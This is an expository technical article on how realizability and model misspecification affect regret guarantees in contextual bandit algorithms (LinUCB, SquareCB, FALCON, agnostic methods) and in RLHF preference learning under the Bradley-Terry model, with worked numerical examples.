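# Realizability and model misspecification in contextual bandits and preference learning

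## The two learning problems and the realizability assumption

Fitting a model to data starts with choosing a class of functions, such as straight lines, decision trees or neural networks of a certain size. Realizability is the assumption that this class contains the function that generated the data, and misspecification is the failure of that assumption. Most performance guarantees for contextual bandits, a standard model of repeated decisions under partial feedback, assume realizability. So do most guarantees for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) note in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* that exact realizability does not typically hold in practice. How useful the guarantees are then depends on what is wrong with the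 class, which is described in terms drawn from the two learning problems.

### Contextual bandits

Suppose a phone app tries to get its users to walk more. Each morning it has data on the user's steps from the day before, the weather, and the day of the week, and it sends one of three messages. By evening it has a number between 0 and 1 for how much the user walked, but no data on what the other two messages would have achieved. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) mentions mobile health and recommendation systems as applications of contextual bandits.

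That is a contextual bandit. In round t the learner sees a context x_t, picks an action a_t from a list of K actions, and observes the reward of that action only. The function f*(x, a) gives the mean reward of action a in context x. Individual rewards scatter around this mean, since two identical mornings can end differently. A policy is a rule that maps contexts to actions, and the best policy π* picks the action with the highest f* in every context. Regret adds up what the learner gives away relative to π* over T rounds:

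Reg(T) = Σ_t [ f*(x_t, π*(x_t)) − f*(x_t, a_t) ]

If the best message for a given morning is worth 0.7 on average and the app sends one worth 0.5, that morning adds 0.2. When regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. When it grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps making mistakes of the same size forever. (Foster and Rakhlin, like many others, write the problem in losses to minimize instead of rewards to maximize, which changes only the signs.)

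There are too many possible contexts to learn about each one separately, so the learner generalizes using a function class F. This is a set of candidate reward functions, such as all linear functions of the features or all functions that a neural network can represent with different weights. The learner typically picks the f in F with the smallest squared error on past rounds, then uses f's predictions to choose the next action. Each f also defines a policy π_f, which takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

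A bandit learner's choices determine what data it collects, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the predictions have no effect on the sample. Suppose that after two weeks the app predicts that the second message does badly on rainy days, and stops sending it on those days. Its records will then contain almost no rainy mornings with that message, so its predictions for them will be extrapolated from dry ones. If the original prediction was wrong, the new data will do little to correct it.

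### What realizability asks for

Formally, realizability is the condition f* ∈ F. *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards* (2012) stated it as the existence of a perfect predictor of the expected reward within the class, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) still uses much the same formulation. The predictor only has to match the mean reward, so individual rewards can be noisy. The condition also doesn't restrict where contexts come from, and Foster and Rakhlin let an adversary choose them. But the predictor must equal the expected reward at every context and every action, including combinations that the learner will rarely or never meet, and nobody can check that from data.

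The usual measure of how badly it fails is the uniform misspecification level:

ε = min over f in F of ( max over all x, a of | f(x, a) − f*(x, a) | )

Each candidate function has a largest error over all inputs, and ε is the smallest of these largest errors. If ε = 0.05, some function in the class is never off by more than 0.05.

The uniform level is a strict measure, because a small, unusual region of the context space can determine its value. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability*, object that it can be very large in fairly benign problems, and use a mean squared error instead. Foster, Gentile and colleagues average the squared error over the contexts that occur, and take the worst case only over the actions available in each. Such an average cannot exceed the uniform level, so bounds stated with it are at least as tight. Plain ε denotes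 the uniform level.

### Projection, and why the data distribution matters

When F does not contain f*, a least-squares fit with unlimited data still converges to the member of F with the smallest mean squared distance from f* under the data distribution. This member is the projection of f* onto F.

The regression textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a simple example. The context x is a single number, the true mean reward is x², and the class consists of all straight lines. The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the covariance is 1/4 − (1/2)(1/3) = 1/12 and the variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, so the slope is 1. The intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, which gives the line x − 1/6. If x is uniform between −1 and 0, the slope is −1. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the covariance is 0 and the best line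 is flat.

| Contexts in the data | Best-fitting line | Prediction at x = 0.8 (truth 0.64) | Prediction at x = −0.8 (truth 0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x − 1/6 | 0.63 | −0.97 |
| −1 to 0 | −x − 1/6 | −0.97 | 0.63 |
| −1 to 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Each of these lines is exactly what an infinite sample would give, so more data would not change them, yet they slope in different directions. Buja and colleagues (2014) prove in *Models as Approximations I* that a least-squares line depends on the data distribution in this way if and only if the true mean function is nonlinear. If the true function were a straight line, all three samples would have given that line.

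The app does not choose the weather, but it chooses on which mornings to send each message, and so it chooses the contexts from which it estimates that message's effect. Under realizability, if the data vary enough to identify f*, those choices affect only how quickly the fit approaches it. Under misspecification, they also affect which function the fit approaches. To keep the target fixed, Krishnamurthy and colleagues define the best in-class approximation with actions drawn uniformly at random, regardless of how the learner chooses its actions.

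The projection also differs from the function that attains ε. On the interval from 0 to 1, the line with the smallest worst-case error for x² is x − 1/8, which gives ε = 1/8. The least-squares line, x − 1/6, is off by 1/6 at both ends. On the interval from −1 to 1, ε rises to 1/2. If contexts fall only between 0.4 and 0.6, some line matches the curve to within 0.005, an error that any realistic amount of noise would hide. Buja and colleagues make the general point that a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range. A good fit on past data is therefore weak evidence of realizability once the learner starts acting outside the range of that data.

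### Two comparators

Regret always measures the learner against some other policy, the comparator, and much confusion about misspecification comes from guarantees that use different ones.

A realizable guarantee compares the learner with π_f*, the policy that the true reward function induces. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) explains the appeal of this comparator. Under realizability no policy can beat it, so small regret necessarily means large total reward. An agnostic guarantee assumes nothing about f* and, as Foster, Gentile and colleagues note, bounds regret to the best policy in a fixed class Π rather than to the true optimum. If the optimal policy earns 0.8 per round and the best policy in Π earns 0.6, an agnostic learner can have zero regret against Π while earning 0.2 less than the optimal policy in every round. Krishnamurthy and colleagues drop the realizability assumption but keep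 the true optimum as the comparator, which adds a term for the error of the class.

The best-in-class predictor in F need not induce the best policy. Suppose the earlier action with reward x², for x between 0 and 1, is compared with an action whose reward is always 0.2. The optimal policy switches to the first action when x² exceeds 0.2, at about x = 0.447. The least-squares line x − 1/6 crosses 0.2 at about x = 0.367, so its policy switches too early and chooses the worse action between those two points. The line x − 0.247 fits the curve less well but crosses 0.2 at the right point, so it induces the optimal policy. F can therefore exclude the true reward function while its induced policies include the optimal one.

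### Learning from comparisons

RLHF starts from comparisons instead of rewards. A person reads a prompt x and two responses, y and y', and marks the better one. The practical reason, according to Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, is that annotators find it easier to compare answers than to give each an absolute score. The rest of the setup matches the bandit. The prompt is the context, a response is an action, and the language model is the policy, which is now random and produces y with probability π(y|x). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same correspondence and treats the whole response as a single decision.

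Something has to connect these labels to rewards, and nearly always it is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits a score r*(x, y) for every response and sets

P(y beats y' given x) = σ( r*(x, y) − r*(x, y') ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves them unchanged, and comparisons can't reveal absolute scores. Fitting a reward model under this assumption amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. The book also says that the model is useful because it gives a simple loss, not because it captures everything that makes preferences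 vary.

The aim in RLHF differs from the plain bandit's as well. The policy should earn a high score without straying far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the same language model before this stage of training:

J(π) = E[ r*(x, y) ] − β KL(π, π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts x and responses y drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses drawn from π, which J then averages over prompts. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference rarely gives. The number β > 0 sets how strongly J penalizes this divergence. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats β simply as the control on how far the policy drifts from the reference.

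*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) restates the closed form of the policy that maximizes J: π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r*(x, y) / β ). Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, with scores 0 and 1. The optimal policy then gives the better answer 11% of the time at β = 10, 23% at β = 1, and 86% at β = 0.25. It never reaches 100%, because the optimal policy keeps some probability on everything the reference policy can produce.

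Regret is still the shortfall J(π*) − J(π), summed over rounds. The comparator π* is the policy with the best tradeoff at the given β, rather than the one with the highest raw score. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) defines the same objective for a learner that observes rewards and for one that observes Bradley-Terry labels. The two learners differ in what they observe, and hence in how they estimate r*.

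In two-stage RLHF, the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons and then optimizes a policy against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy straight to the comparisons.

### Three places where a class can be wrong

Misspecification is the error that remains however much data is collected. A fit to a thousand comparisons will miss the projection by some margin, and a million comparisons will shrink that margin but not the distance from the projection to the truth. In preference learning, misspecification can enter at three separate points.

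Reward-class misspecification means that a true score r* exists but the reward class does not contain it. For example, a reward model whose only input is the length of an answer cannot score the answer's accuracy. This is the same failure as f* ∉ F in a bandit, and a richer class can in principle remove it.

Preference misspecification means that no true score exists, because the log-odds of people's preferences are not differences of scores. Bradley-Terry implies that log-odds add up. If answer A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. If people choose A over C only 73% of the time, no scores reproduce all three numbers, even though everyone can agree on the order A, B, C. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, distinguish this structural failure from limited model capacity,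 since a larger reward model cannot fix it. This failure also leaves r* undefined in the objective J. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore assumes, in its result for the realizable case, both that Bradley-Terry holds and that the hypothesis set contains r*. Wu and colleagues show that realizability does not depend on scores, because they also analyze a class of pairwise preference probabilities and assume only that the true probabilities belong to it.

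Policy-class misspecification means that the policies available for training do not include π*. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number that lengthens or shortens all answers alike. If people want longer answers to history questions and shorter ones to arithmetic questions, a reward model can score both correctly, but no setting of that number will satisfy both preferences. This problem does not arise separately in the plain bandit, because the learner's policy is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. In RLHF, the reward model and the policy are usually two different networks. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion, and they treat r* ∉ F and π* ∉ Π as conditions that can each hold without the other.

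## How contextual bandit guarantees use realizability

In the plain contextual bandit, only the reward class F can be misspecified. The learner can reduce its error relative to the best function in F, but the guarantee requires a small error relative to the true reward function f*. Under realizability, f* is in F, so the two errors are the same. The proof for each algorithm relies on this at an identifiable step.

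### LinUCB and the confidence ellipsoid

LinUCB is the standard algorithm for linear rewards. Each action a in context x has a vector φ(x, a) of d features, scaled to length at most 1. In the walking app, the features might encode the message, the weather and yesterday's steps. The class F consists of the functions f_θ(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩, which sum the features with weights θ. Under realizability, f* = f_θ* for some weights θ*.

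LinUCB first estimates the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ‖θ‖² on large weights. If φ_s is the feature vector of the action chosen in round s and r_s is its reward, then

V_t = λI + Σ_{s<t} φ_s φ_sᵀ and θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ_{s<t} φ_s r_s.

The matrix V_t measures how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space. The algorithm then draws an ellipsoid around the estimate:

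C_t = { θ : (θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (θ − θ̂_t) ≤ β_t² }

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in the others. A radius β_t of order √(d log t) is enough for it to contain θ* in every round with high probability.

Finally, LinUCB scores each action by the highest reward that any θ in the ellipsoid predicts for it, and picks the action with the highest score. The score equals ⟨θ̂_t, φ(x_t, a)⟩ + β_t w_t(a), where the width w_t(a) is the square root of φ(x_t, a)ᵀ V_t⁻¹ φ(x_t, a). Suppose the features only indicate which message the app sends, λ = 1, and the app has sent the first message 100 times and the second once. The widths are 1/√101 ≈ 0.10 and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. With β_t = 1 and estimated rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, the scores are 0.70 and 1.01, so the app sends the second message, mostly because it has sent that message only once before.

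The regret bound follows in three steps:

1. If θ* lies in C_t, the optimal action's score is at least its true mean reward. The chosen action's score is at least as high again, and it exceeds that action's own true reward by at most 2β_t w_t(a_t). So the regret in round t is at most 2β_t w_t(a_t).
2. The widths cannot stay large, because playing an action with a large width adds data in exactly that direction. For λ ≥ 1, the squared widths of the chosen actions sum to at most 2d log(1 + T/(λd)).
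3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the widths themselves sum to at most the square root of T times that quantity. Multiplying by the radius gives regret of order d√T, up to logarithms.

For a linear class with K actions, Foster and Rakhlin cite a 2011 bound of order √(dT log³(KT)), which is smaller by a factor of √d and depends on K only through a logarithm.

Step 1 is where the proof uses realizability. Substituting r_s = ⟨θ*, φ_s⟩ + η_s, where η_s is noise, into the formula for the estimate gives

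θ̂_t − θ* = V_t⁻¹ ( Σ_{s<t} φ_s η_s − λθ* ).

The noise has mean zero given everything that came before it, so its contributions largely cancel, and a slowly growing radius covers the remainder. If f* is not linear, there is no θ* for the ellipsoid to contain. A linear function that stays within ε of f* can take its place, but each reward then also includes the gap b_s between f* and that function, which adds a term Σ φ_s b_s to the sum. These gaps need not cancel, since the same action in the same context produces the same gap every time. In the norm that defines the ellipsoid, the extra term can reach about ε√t. At ε = 0.05 that is 5 after 10,000 rounds and 50 after a million, while √(log t) only rises from 3.0 to 3.7. Eventually the ellipsoid can exclude even the best linear approximation, and the optimal action's score can fall below its true reward. Nothing then ensures that the learner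 tries that action, however small the ellipsoid has become.

### SquareCB: regression in place of confidence sets

Confidence sets are hard to extend beyond linear functions. *Bypassing the Monster* explains that the sets have to shrink at each context, while a regression guarantee for a general class only bounds the average error over contexts. An earlier algorithm that built confidence bounds from regression for general classes can have regret proportional to T even under realizability.

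SquareCB, the algorithm of Foster and Rakhlin, does without confidence sets. It calls an online regression oracle, which predicts the reward in each round before observing it. The oracle's total squared error may exceed that of the best function in F by at most an amount Reg_Sq(T), and this must hold for every sequence of contexts and actions. SquareCB turns the predictions ŷ(a) into probabilities by inverse gap weighting, a rule that Abe and Long had used for linear bandits in 1999. If b is the action with the highest prediction, every other action gets

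p(a) = 1 / ( K + γ( ŷ(b) − ŷ(a) ) )

and b gets the remaining probability. Suppose the app predicts 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 for its three messages. With γ = 20, the second message gets 1/(3 + 20 × 0.1) = 1/5 and the third gets 1/(3 + 20 × 0.4) = 1/11.

| γ | First message (predicted 0.7) | Second message (0.6) | Third message (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.323 | 0.294 |
| 20 | 0.709 | 0.200 | 0.091 |
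| 400 | 0.971 | 0.023 | 0.006 |

A larger γ makes the algorithm rely more on the predictions. Exploration adds little predicted regret, because an action with predicted gap Δ adds Δ/(K + γΔ) per round on average, which is always less than 1/γ.

The proof starts by converting prediction error into regret. Let e_t² be the squared error (ŷ_t(a) − f*(x_t, a))², averaged over the actions the rule might draw. Then

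average regret in round t ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) e_t².

Suppose the predicted reward of the best action a* is Δ below the highest predicted reward. If the prediction for a* is too low by z, then by elementary algebra z is at most (γ p(a*)/4) z² + 1/(γ p(a*)). Under inverse gap weighting, the last term equals K/γ + Δ. This Δ cancels the predicted gap, so the true reward of a* exceeds the highest predicted reward by at most K/γ plus the squared-error term. The remaining terms account for the reward lost by exploring and for any overestimates of the actions played.

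None of this needs f* ∈ F. Foster and Rakhlin point out that an adversary could choose a new f* in every round and the inequality would still hold. F matters only for the claim that e_t² is small on average, because the oracle's guarantee compares its loss on observed rewards with that of the best function in the class:

Σ_t (ŷ_t(a_t) − r_t)² − min over f in F of Σ_t ( f(x_t, a_t) − r_t )² ≤ Reg_Sq(T)

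If f* ∈ F, the minimum loss over F is no larger than the loss of f*, so the oracle's loss exceeds that of f* by at most Reg_Sq(T). Since the noise averages to zero, the expected excess equals the expected total squared distance between the predictions and f*. If f* ∉ F, then f* can have a lower loss than every function in F. Even if the oracle matches the best function in F, its total squared distance from f* can still grow in proportion to T.

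Under realizability, summing over rounds gives about 2KT/γ + (γ/4) Reg_Sq(T), and a γ of order √(KT/Reg_Sq(T)) balances the two terms. The full theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Reg(T) ≤ 4√( KT · Reg_Sq(T) ) + 8√( KT log(2/δ) ).

For a finite class, some oracle achieves Reg_Sq(T) ≤ 2 log|F|. With 1,000 candidate functions, three actions and δ = 0.05, the regret bound is about 0.05 per round over a million rounds. Over 10,000 rounds it is 0.52 per round, which is close to useless for rewards between 0 and 1. For linear functions, the regret bound is of order √(dKT log(T/d)). It grows faster with K than the 2011 linear bound, but it holds even when an adversary chooses contexts in response to the learner's past actions.

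Realizability does not guarantee fast learning, even when one action is clearly better in each context. Foster and Rakhlin construct noiseless, realizable problems with two actions, in which the gap between the actions always exceeds 0.25 and F contains at most √(2T) functions. Every algorithm has expected regret of at least √T/16 on at least one of these problems.

### FALCON: ordinary least squares and few refits

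For a general finite class F, the known optimal online oracle takes time proportional to |F| in every round, according to *Bypassing the Monster*. FALCON, which Simchi-Levi and Xu introduced in that paper, needs only an offline oracle that fits F to a batch of past data by ordinary least squares. However, it requires contexts to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

FALCON divides the T rounds into epochs. At the start of each epoch, it fits a function f̂_m to the data so far and uses inverse gap weighting with that function until the epoch ends. The parameter γ_m grows from epoch to epoch, roughly as √(Kn/log|F|), where n is the number of past rounds. If each epoch ends at twice the round where the previous one ended, FALCON makes about 20 fits over a million rounds. If the developer knows T in advance, five epochs are enough for the same million rounds, with the first four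 ending at about rounds 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 843,000. The regret is of order √(KT log|F|) up to very small logarithmic factors, which is optimal.

The proof has to deal with a mismatch between past and future actions. Least squares controls the average squared error on the kind of data that produced the fit, with actions drawn as in earlier epochs, but the next epoch draws its actions differently. For any policy π, and with p the earlier action probabilities, Cauchy-Schwarz gives

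| predicted reward of π − true reward of π | ≤ √( E[ 1/p(π(x)|x) ] · E[ (f̂ − f*)² ] )

where the last average is over the earlier data distribution. If the app chose the second message with probability 0.01 on every rainy day, then 1/p is 100 on those days, and its prediction for a policy of always sending that message in the rain can be off by ten times the root-mean-square error.

Inverse gap weighting keeps this factor small for policies with low predicted regret, because it guarantees that E[1/p(π(x)|x)] is at most K plus γ times the predicted regret of π. The learner therefore gets accurate estimates for these policies. Its estimates for policies with high predicted regret can be poor, but this does little harm unless those policies are actually good. *Bypassing the Monster* rules that out by induction over the epochs, and the same induction shows that every policy's true regret is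 at most twice its predicted regret plus 5.15K/γ_m. FALCON's own predicted regret is at most K/γ_m, so its true regret per round is of the same order.

Realizability affects the guarantee through the error E[(f̂ − f*)²], which falls to zero roughly as log|F|/n for n data points when f* ∈ F. The proof for FALCON+, a version that accepts any offline regression method, requires only a known upper bound on the distance between f̂ and f*, which the algorithm uses to set γ_m. This is a weaker assumption than f* ∈ F, but developers rarely know the bound. If F does not contain f*, the error levels off above zero, and γ_m should level off too. A developer who assumes f* ∈ F will keep raising γ_m, which reduces exploration even though the predictions have stopped improving.

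### Offline oracles beyond a short list of actions

SquareCB and FALCON choose actions by essentially the same rule, yet their proofs look very different. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, derive the rule from an optimization problem that also covers large action sets. In each context their algorithm, OE2D, picks the action distribution p that minimizes the largest value, over all comparators λ, of

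predicted reward of λ − predicted reward of p + Coverage(p, λ) / γ.

Coverage here is a ratio, maximized over pairs of functions in F. The numerator is the squared difference between the two functions' predictions of λ's average reward. The denominator is the mean squared difference between their predictions for actions drawn from p, plus a small constant to prevent division by zero. When coverage is small, two functions that make the same predictions on the learner's data must also make nearly the same prediction of λ's average reward.

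Computing this quantity exactly is NP-hard for general classes, so OE2D uses a tractable upper bound instead. With K separate actions, the upper bound for a single action is 1/p(a), and the solution is p(a) = 1/(ν + γΔ_a), where Δ_a is the predicted gap and ν makes the probabilities sum to one. For the app's predictions at γ = 20, this gives probabilities of 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10, which is slightly more exploration than SquareCB's 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09.

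The regret is of order √(DT log|F|), up to logarithmic factors, and the algorithm needs about log T fits. For K separate actions, D equals K. If rewards are linear in d features, with weights that may change from context to context, D equals d regardless of the number of actions. D can also be 1/h if the comparator may give no action more than 1/h times its share under a base distribution. This weaker comparator makes a very large action set manageable. Qin and Zhang also bound the regret at each context by the prediction errors at that same context, whereas earlier proofs for offline oracles mostly used averages over contexts. They suggest this could matter for guaranteeing treatment quality to every patient, but the bound alone doesn't quite provide that guarantee, because least squares still controls the prediction error only on average.

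According to Qin and Zhang, realizability enters their analysis only in the lemma that applies coverage to f̂ − f*. Coverage limits disagreements between members of F, so it limits f̂ − f* only if f* is in F. Their claim holds for the argument that takes the oracle's accuracy as given. When they extend the analysis to classes that don't contain f*, they also have to redo the oracle's error bound, since least squares no longer converges to f*.

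The extension replaces f* with a function in F that stays within ε of it everywhere, and adds the cost of the replacement to the bound. (The paper writes √B for the uniform level ε.) The resulting regret is of order

√( DT log|F| ) + εT√D

up to logarithms. The second term grows in proportion to T. As in FALCON+, the algorithm must know the error level in advance, because it sets γ_m = √( D / (ε² + log(|F|T/δ)/τ_{m−1}) ), where τ_{m−1} is the number of rounds before the epoch. However long the algorithm runs, γ_m never exceeds √D/ε. With three actions and ε = 0.05 the ceiling is about 35. Under SquareCB's version of the rule, an action predicted to be 0.1 behind the leader would then keep a probability of at least 15% forever.

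### The agnostic route

An agnostic learner doesn't need F to contain f*, because it never fits a reward function. It starts from a finite class Π of N policies and estimates how much reward each would have earned. *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) fills in the rewards of the actions not taken using inverse propensity scoring, the standard method, which divides each observed reward by the probability of choosing the action that produced it and assigns zero to every other action.

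Suppose the app sends the second message with probability 0.2 and observes a reward of 0.6. It credits that message with 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the morning and the other two with 0. This credit is correct on average, since 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The calculation needs only the observed reward and the probabilities the app set. It makes no assumption about f*, so a misspecified reward class cannot bias the estimate. However, the estimate can have high variance, because an action with probability 0.01 gets a credit of up to 100 whenever it is chosen.

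The older algorithm EXP4 keeps a weight on every policy in Π and updates all the weights multiplicatively in each round. Its regret relative to the best policy in Π is of order √(KT log N), which grows slowly with N, so the class can be enormous. But EXP4's running time is generally proportional to N. For example, ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 contexts, and choosing one of three messages in each context gives 3^1024 policies. The logarithm of that number is about 1,125, so regret per round can still be small in a long enough experiment, but no computer can store a separate weight for each policy because the number of policies has 489 digits.

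Later algorithms search Π through a classification oracle, which takes a list of contexts with a reward for every action and returns the policy in Π with the highest total reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that researchers then measure running time in oracle calls, implicitly assuming that each call is reasonably fast. *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011) used such an oracle. Agarwal and colleagues say its optimal-regret algorithm needs about T⁵ calls over T rounds, even with an improved schedule, while their own needs about √(KT/log N). With three actions, a million policies and a million rounds, their algorithm needs roughly 470 calls, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors, compared with 10³⁰ for the 2011 algorithm.

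The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues maintains a distribution over a small number of policies that satisfies two conditions. The average estimated regret over the distribution must be low. For every policy in Π, the average of 1/p for the actions it recommends must also stay below a limit, which is tighter for policies with lower estimated regret. FALCON satisfies almost the same two conditions, but over all possible policies and without solving for them, because inverse gap weighting meets them automatically. *Bypassing the Monster* attributes this difference to realizability. When a reward model supplies the estimates, the size of F determines how well they generalize, and the set of policies can be arbitrarily large. Inverse propensity scoring uses no reward model, so the learner has to limit Π and search it explicitly.

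That search makes the agnostic approach harder to compute. Least squares has a closed-form solution for linear classes and works well with gradient methods for many others. Foster and Rakhlin note that the classification problem is intractable even for simple policy classes, so implementations use heuristics. The regret theorem assumes that the oracle returns the best policy, which a heuristic may not do. Simpler methods that explore uniformly at random need only one oracle call per round, but their regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

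Let Π consist of the policies π_f for f in a finite F. Π has at most |F| members, so the agnostic learner's regret bound is of order √(KT log|F|), the same as FALCON's. If f* ∈ F, then π_f* ∈ Π, and the agnostic learner also competes with the true optimum. If f* ∉ F, its guarantee against the best policy in Π still holds, but that policy may be worse than the true optimum. The size of this gap depends on which policies Π contains, not on how well F fits the rewards. In the earlier example of the reward x², there is no gap if Π includes the policy that switches at the right point. If the best action instead changed several times as x increased, no line would induce the optimal policy, and the agnostic learner could have zero regret against Π while choosing badly over whole ranges of x.

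Enlarging Π reduces this loss but slows learning. At the extreme, the class of all policies on M contexts has log N = M log K, and the bound becomes √(KTM log K). This is informative only when T is much larger than KM log K, so the learner would need to see a typical context many times, which using a function class was meant to avoid.

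## What a model error costs in regret, and when it costs nothing

A learner that keeps a reward model, for the convenience of least squares, pays for the model's error in regret. For linear rewards with d features and uniform misspecification level ε, the standard worst-case guarantee is of order

d√T + ε√d · T

up to logarithms. The first term is the cost of estimating the weights from noisy rewards, which the learner pays under realizability too. The second term is the cost of the model error.

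If d = 100, ε = 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first term is 100/√T per round, which is 1 after 10,000 rounds, 0.1 after a million and 0.01 after 100 million. The second term stays at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 per round. After a million rounds, more data can at most halve the guarantee, from 0.2 to 0.1. The learner may keep losing about 0.1 per round even though some linear function is never off by more than 0.01.

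### How an error of ε grows to ε√d

Repeated trials average out the noise in an action's reward but not the model error, and the factor √d appears when one prediction combines many of these errors. Suppose the learner tests 100 actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest 0, and estimates one weight from each. Another action has the value 0.1 for all 100 features, so its predicted reward is 0.1 times the sum of the weights. If model error makes each weight too high by 0.01, the prediction is too high by 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is √100 times the error in each weight.

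Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz showed in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) that choosing the test actions carefully keeps the loss to about this size. They use a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz on the design of experiments, which gives a list of at most 4d log log d + 16 test actions, or about 627 for d = 100, even with millions of actions available. The prediction for any action is a weighted sum of the test rewards, and the absolute weights add up to at most √(2d). Without noise, the action with the highest prediction is therefore at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)) worse than the best action. In the example this is 0.30, compared with 0.1 when the constants are left out.

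Supervised learning has no such factor. Lattimore and colleagues point out that with n random examples, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε². A supervised learner is scored on its average error over all predictions, whereas a bandit learner acts on its highest prediction, which is often one of the worst overestimates.

If the available actions change from round to round, the learner cannot run a fixed list of tests. Lattimore and colleagues instead modify LinUCB by adding ε Σ_s |φ(x, a)ᵀ V_t⁻¹ φ_s| to each action's score. This term is the most that model errors of at most ε in the past rewards could have lowered the prediction. The learner must know ε to compute it. Regret is then of order d√T + ε√d · T, up to logarithmic factors.

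Ordinary LinUCB has no such protection, and they give an example in which it fails badly. During the first half of the rounds only one action is available at a time, with features alternating between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The nearby linear function has weights (1/2, −1/2), so it predicts rewards of ε/2 and −ε/2. Model errors of −ε and +ε reverse both signs, and least squares converges to the weights (−1/2, 1/2). In the second half the learner chooses between an action with features (2, 1), which is worth 1/2, and one with features (0, 0), which is worth nothing. Its weights predict −1/2 for the better action. At ε = 0.1 and a million rounds, the confidence bonus raises that only to about −0.13, so LinUCB picks the worthless action. Zero features add nothing to the regression, so the mistake never corrects itself. The loss is 1/2 per round for any ε, however small, if the first half is long enough.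 (The paper puts the total at T/2, but these rewards give T/4.)

### One good action among many that look the same

Lattimore and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid the factor √d in general. They adapt an argument that Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang made about reinforcement learning in 2019. The argument uses the fact that a high-dimensional space has room for far more than d directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other.

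1. Take K feature vectors of length 1 whose inner products with one another are at most c in size. Such vectors exist for c = √(8 log K/(d−1)).
2. Pick one action a* at random and give it a mean reward of h. All other actions have reward 0.
3. The linear function with weights h·φ(a*) predicts exactly h for a*, and at most hc in size for every other action. The misspecification level is therefore at most hc.

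For a given ε, the hidden action can thus be better than the rest by

h = ε/c = ε √( (d−1)/(8 log K) ).

Until the learner tries a*, it observes only zeros, as it would if any other untried action were the good one. The features don't help it choose which action to try next. Even without noise, it needs (K+1)/2 tries on average to find a*, and its regret is at least h times the smaller of T and (K−1)/2.

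With d = 100, K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, c is 0.747 and h is 0.0134. The learner loses 0.0134 per round for about 500 rounds, or 6.7 in total. That is much less than 0.1 per round, because the factor √(8 log K) is 7.4 and cancels most of √d = 10. The 8 is somewhat pessimistic. Among 1,000 random directions in 100 dimensions the largest inner product is a little under 0.5, which would allow an advantage of about 0.02. The construction becomes severe only in much higher dimensions. With 10,000 features and 100,000 actions, the formula gives h = 0.104 at the same ε, and the learner gains nothing for about 50,000 rounds. (The published proof leaves out ε when it sets h, which would make the model error 1 instead of ε. Putting it back gives the theorem as stated.)

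The lower bound applies only while T is below about K/2. After that, the learner can have tried every action, and a bandit algorithm that ignores the features will eventually settle on the best one. For a fixed list of actions, the term ε√d · T therefore applies when the list is too long to try out, which is also the only case where features are needed.

### Uninformative features and sparse weights

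Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, replied that the hard example relies on features that are uninformative, even though they approximate the rewards accurately. In the instance above, a function that predicts 0 everywhere is exactly right about 999 actions out of 1,000. The features meet the accuracy requirement without narrowing down where the reward is. They also compare the example with earlier positive results based on the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which past observations never determine the next reward. They find that the example violates the assumptions of those results, so it does not contradict them.

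This reply weakens the claim that misspecified features make learning intractable in general. But it does not restore the guarantee, because ε measures only accuracy. A developer who knows that ε = 0.01 still does not know whether the features are uninformative in this way.

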